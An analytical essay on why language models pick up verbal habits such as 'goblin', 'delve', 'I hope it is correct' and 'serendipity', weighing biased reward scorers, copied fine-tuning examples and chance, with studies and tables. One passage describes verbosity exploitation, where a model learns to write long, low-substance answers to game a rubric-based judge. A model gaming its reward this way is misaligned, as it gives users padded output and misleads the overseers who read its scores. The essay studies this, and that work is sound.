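OpenAI's comparison of outputs for the same task is close to a measurement of ΔP, with average scores in place of success rates. Outputs with the word "goblin" usually scored higher than outputs without it, so the first increase in its use came from a real contingency between the word and reward, produced by a flawed scorer. The goblins were useless to the reader but earned reward, so they were not a superstition by the definition used here.

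The scorer may have favoured playful writing rather than the word "goblin" itself, and playful answers may have contained more goblins. The word could then have become more common along with the playfulness, without receiving much credit itself. Scoring some outputs again with the creatures deleted would distinguish these possibilities, but OpenAI reports no such test.

The reward also doesn't explain why the creature was so often a goblin and not, say, a dragon. The model may already have tended towards goblins, or the scorer may have rated them higher. Goblins may also have got slightly ahead by luck in the early updates, and training may then have widened the lead because the model sampled them more often. In that case, the scorer would have rewarded whimsical creatures in general, and the choice of goblins would have been partly accidental.

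The increase without the Nerdy instructions is transfer. The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written under those instructions, but an update in one context also affects others. Suppose an update adds 0.7 to the logit of "goblin" in both settings. This roughly doubles the odds of the word in each, so a rate of one goblin per 100 Nerdy answers becomes two per 100, and a rate of one per 10,000 ordinary answers becomes two per 10,000. The nearly equal proportional increases that OpenAI measured are consistent with such a shared change. The ordinary rewards in the other settings evidently did little to counteract the increase.

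The third stage, supervised fine-tuning, needs no reward. Developers train a model to imitate example answers, and OpenAI points out that these often include outputs from earlier models. This training makes the tokens in the examples more likely, and no failed answers counteract the increases. The same is true of positive-only training, which mostly boosted formatting and template tokens in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

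However, copying alone does not amplify a habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1 per cent of its answers and trains on examples that mention them in 1 per cent, the rate should stay about the same on average. It rises if the examples mention goblins more often than the model would, for instance because developers selected high-scoring answers or included Nerdy ones. The goblins in GPT-5.5 are consistent with this, but the faulty reward signal may also have been active while that model trained. OpenAI does not describe a version trained without the goblin examples, so its account of the loop is plausible but untested.

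### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more frequent in scientific writing after ChatGPT appeared. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tracked such words through more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of those published in 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) listed several possible causes, including the training text, the sampling settings and human feedback, but could not determine how much each contributed.

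Juzek and Ward (2025) tested human feedback directly in a follow-up paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B and had each version write the rest. The base version had learned only from general text, while the instruct version had also gone through fine-tuning and training on human preferences. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, compared with 51.4 for the instruct version, and "underscore" 4.3 times, compared with 124.9. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

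Juzek and Ward then asked whether people prefer such words. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless responses, they had 4,039 ratings, and participants chose the version with more of the favoured words in 52.4 per cent of them.

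Even a preference this small could matter. In the earlier illustration of chance drift, the effect of a one-percentage-point reward advantage grew to ten times the size of the drift within 1,000 updates. If the preference is real, the overused words are another case where reward depends on a behavior because the scorer is biased, and here the bias comes from the raters. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

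But the statistical evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs, and its estimate is also 52.4 per cent. Juzek and Ward report this estimate as highly significant, but their test compares it with zero, not with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The standard error works out at about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50. Guessing would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

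The results for individual words are also mixed. "Nuanced" had the largest proportional increase between the two models, yet participants chose the wordier version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Participants may already have recognised the word as a sign of AI writing. Juzek and Ward did not test "delve", because they removed every version that contained one of the 21 best-known AI words.

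Similar explanations exist for long answers and lists, again with less direct evidence than in the goblin case. Zhang and colleagues, whom Juzek and Ward cite, found in 2024 that subtle differences in people's preferences for formatting such as bold type and emoji could substantially change a model's behaviour after preference training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes verbosity exploitation, a failure that occurs in training where a judge scores answers against written criteria. The model learns to write long answers with little substance because the criteria reward completeness. This is also a contingency, since the length earns the reward.

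The cause of language models' "not X but Y" habit is mostly a guess. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), named after the rhetorical figure of correcting oneself for emphasis, says human ratings are probably decisive. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares human writing with the output of finished models and measures no model from before preference training.

### Habits copied from examples

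Some habits come from the example answers used in fine-tuning. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model whose training data is all public. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics questions with "I hope it is correct". This phrase appears in over 100,000 of its training examples, including 93 per cent of those with parts numbered 1 and 2.

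Murray and colleagues trained new models with different mixtures of these examples. When none of the examples contained the phrase, the model never used it, which rules out the original training text as the source. When they added examples of the same kind without the phrase, the model used it less often. The model used the phrase roughly as often as it had seen it in the examples, without any reward selecting for it.

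The phrase also survived the later stages of Tülu 3's training, which included rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. The covariance formula may explain this, because a phrase that appears in nearly every completion gets almost no net push in either direction. Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in how later training affected three other habits learned from examples. It strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

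Habits can change at several points in training, so measuring them at every stage is more informative than comparing only the first and last versions. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, did this for open models that come with a saved copy from each stage. He gave each copy 96 requests such as "Name a tree" and compared its answers with the most common ones from 105 commercial and open models. He also asked each copy to pick any word. Across the 105 models, the most common choice was "serendipity", at 46 per cent of answers. The table shows the results for OLMo 3.1 32B.

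| Stage of training | Answers that matched the commonest one (%) | "Serendipity" when asked for any word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General text only | 23 | 0 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 54 | 14 |
| After preference training | 58 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 57 | 2 |

The largest change came with fine-tuning, before the model had received any reward, and the later stages made "serendipity" rarer. The fine-tuning data contained the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, so frequent exposure is a poor explanation. In 68 per cent of the 96 categories, the original model already ranked the most common answer first among the leading candidates, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Fine-tuning left this figure unchanged, and seems to have made the model settle on answers it already favoured.

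This weakens Juzek and Ward's case a little. They attribute the difference between the two Llama versions to preference training, arguing that nothing else in the later training is known to cause overused words. In OLMo, fine-tuning on examples caused most of the effect. But Parikh measured single-word answers, and overused words in scientific prose may have different causes.

### Is it reasonable to copy everything?

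Oks argues that strange habits are inevitable when a capable learner gets one score for a complex output. He uses an example from Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution. People who live mainly on maize can develop pellagra, a deadly disease, unless they soak the grain in an alkaline mixture of water and ash. Farmers in ancient Mesoamerica did this, and some also blew on the maize before cooking it, which had no effect. A neighbour who knew only that the whole procedure kept a family healthy would do best to copy all of it. Oks says that a model that cannot tell which features of its output earned the reward would likewise do best to reproduce them all.

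This is sound advice for someone who has seen one success, particularly when an unnecessary step takes little effort and skipping a necessary one may be fatal. But suppose the neighbour can observe four families. One soaks the maize and blows on it, one only soaks it, one only blows on it and one does neither. The two families that soak it stay healthy and the other two fall ill. Soaking has a ΔP of 1 and blowing has a ΔP of 0, even though each family's health is a single score for everything it did. GRPO makes this kind of comparison when it scores several completions of one prompt against each other.

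Comparing families cannot show whether blowing on maize matters if every family that soaks its maize also blows on it, and comparing only a few families can mislead by chance. Oks's argument therefore applies best to short training runs, rare phrases and features that nearly always occur together.

The goblins are a poor example of Oks's argument because they were not incidental to the reward. He writes that including a goblin usually raised the score. He also says, citing OpenAI, that human raters gave these scores, but OpenAI says "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors and does not mention raters. The scores could have come from a reward model trained on human choices or from another model that judged the answers against a description of the personality.

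Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model's prediction at every token, as the original training does. Oks incorrectly describes it as scoring whole outputs, like reinforcement learning. A single score for the whole output therefore cannot explain why the model writes "I hope it is correct". The model copied the phrase because its fine-tuning examples contained it and few similar examples lacked it.

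Murray and colleagues' other main experiment shows how much contrasting examples matter. Tülu 3's data included about 250 examples that corrected a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. After training on them, the model began to deny true claims, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the corrections reduced the error, but so did keeping them and adding questions with true premises. The added questions gave the model examples from which to learn the difference between true and false premises.

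Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ran a more general test in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted misleading correlations in the data for three training methods, one that imitates examples and two that learn from preferences or ratings. Performance often, but not always, fell when the correlations were stronger, and no method was consistently the most robust. Coarse or biased feedback can lead a model to learn irrelevant features, but does not always do so.

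### Would a second run produce the same habits?

Skinner's birds took up different movements, and he regarded this as evidence that the movements arose by accident. The equivalent test for language models is to repeat reward training with the same model, data and scorer but different random draws, and see whether different words become habits. A search of the literature found no study that has done this for verbal habits. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which repeated fine-tuning three times to study cognitive biases, notes that such comparisons are rare because training large models is expensive.

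*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned the same model to reason in Greek and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. The reasoning was similar in length across the runs, averaging 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers that left out the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Some formatting habits can therefore vary greatly by chance. However, this was fine-tuning, not reward training, and three runs give only a rough idea of the range.

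The original training on general text also gives different results from run to run. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that separately trained models agree sooner and more reliably on common words and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rarer words and content words. Verbal habits such as "goblin" and "delve" are rarer content words, so models may already differ in their use of them before any training with rewards.

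The clearest evidence that chance can create a phrase comes from models trained on their own text. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, had a small model continue 4,200 passages, used a quality filter to keep 2,100 of the continuations, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The new copy wrote the next set. The process used no reward.

The phrases came from the way the software draws tokens. At each step it assigns a random number to every token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If all the texts in a batch share the same numbers, a token with a very small number will win in many unrelated texts. In Liu and Han's formula, a token with a probability of 0.1 and a random number of 0.05 has a 64 per cent chance of winning. If fine-tuning on those texts raises its probability to 0.3, it wins 89 per cent of the time when the same number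 comes up again, compared with 30 per cent on average with a fresh number.

Liu and Han tested this by varying whether the texts in a batch shared their random numbers and whether each generation reused the same numbers. The table shows how varied one model's writing was after three generations. The starting value was at least 98 per cent.

| Numbers shared across the batch | Same numbers in every generation | Four-word sequences that were unique (%) |
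|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2 |
| Yes | No | 95.5 |
| No | Yes | 99.8 |
| No | No | 99.9 |

When all the texts shared the same random numbers and every generation repeated them, a single phrase ended up in nearly every text. The model partly learned the phrase, and still opened 46 per cent of its texts with it when Liu and Han gave each text its own random numbers. When the random numbers changed from one generation to the next, no phrase became dominant. This agrees with the mathematics of reward training, in which lucky and unlucky updates largely cancel. It also suggests that reusing a model's outputs would not have turned a few chance mentions of goblins into a lasting habit unless something repeatedly favoured goblins, as the Nerdy reward did.

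Comparing models from different companies is a rough substitute for repeating a training run, since each company trains separately. The 105 models in Parikh's survey came from more than twenty developers but gave very similar answers. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of their answers to "Name a tree", compared with 31 per cent of first answers in a study of American students. If most habits were accidents of a single run, they should differ between companies. Shared training text and similar fine-tuning are therefore more likely causes than the same accident in every company, although developers who train on one another's outputs could spread a single accident widely.

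Parikh did find some differences between families. Models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general tendencies predict, and for 56 of 93 models the most similar model was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected. This pattern could come from a chance habit that later models inherited, or from a reward signal or set of examples that only one company uses. OpenAI's models acquired their habit of mentioning goblins in the second way.
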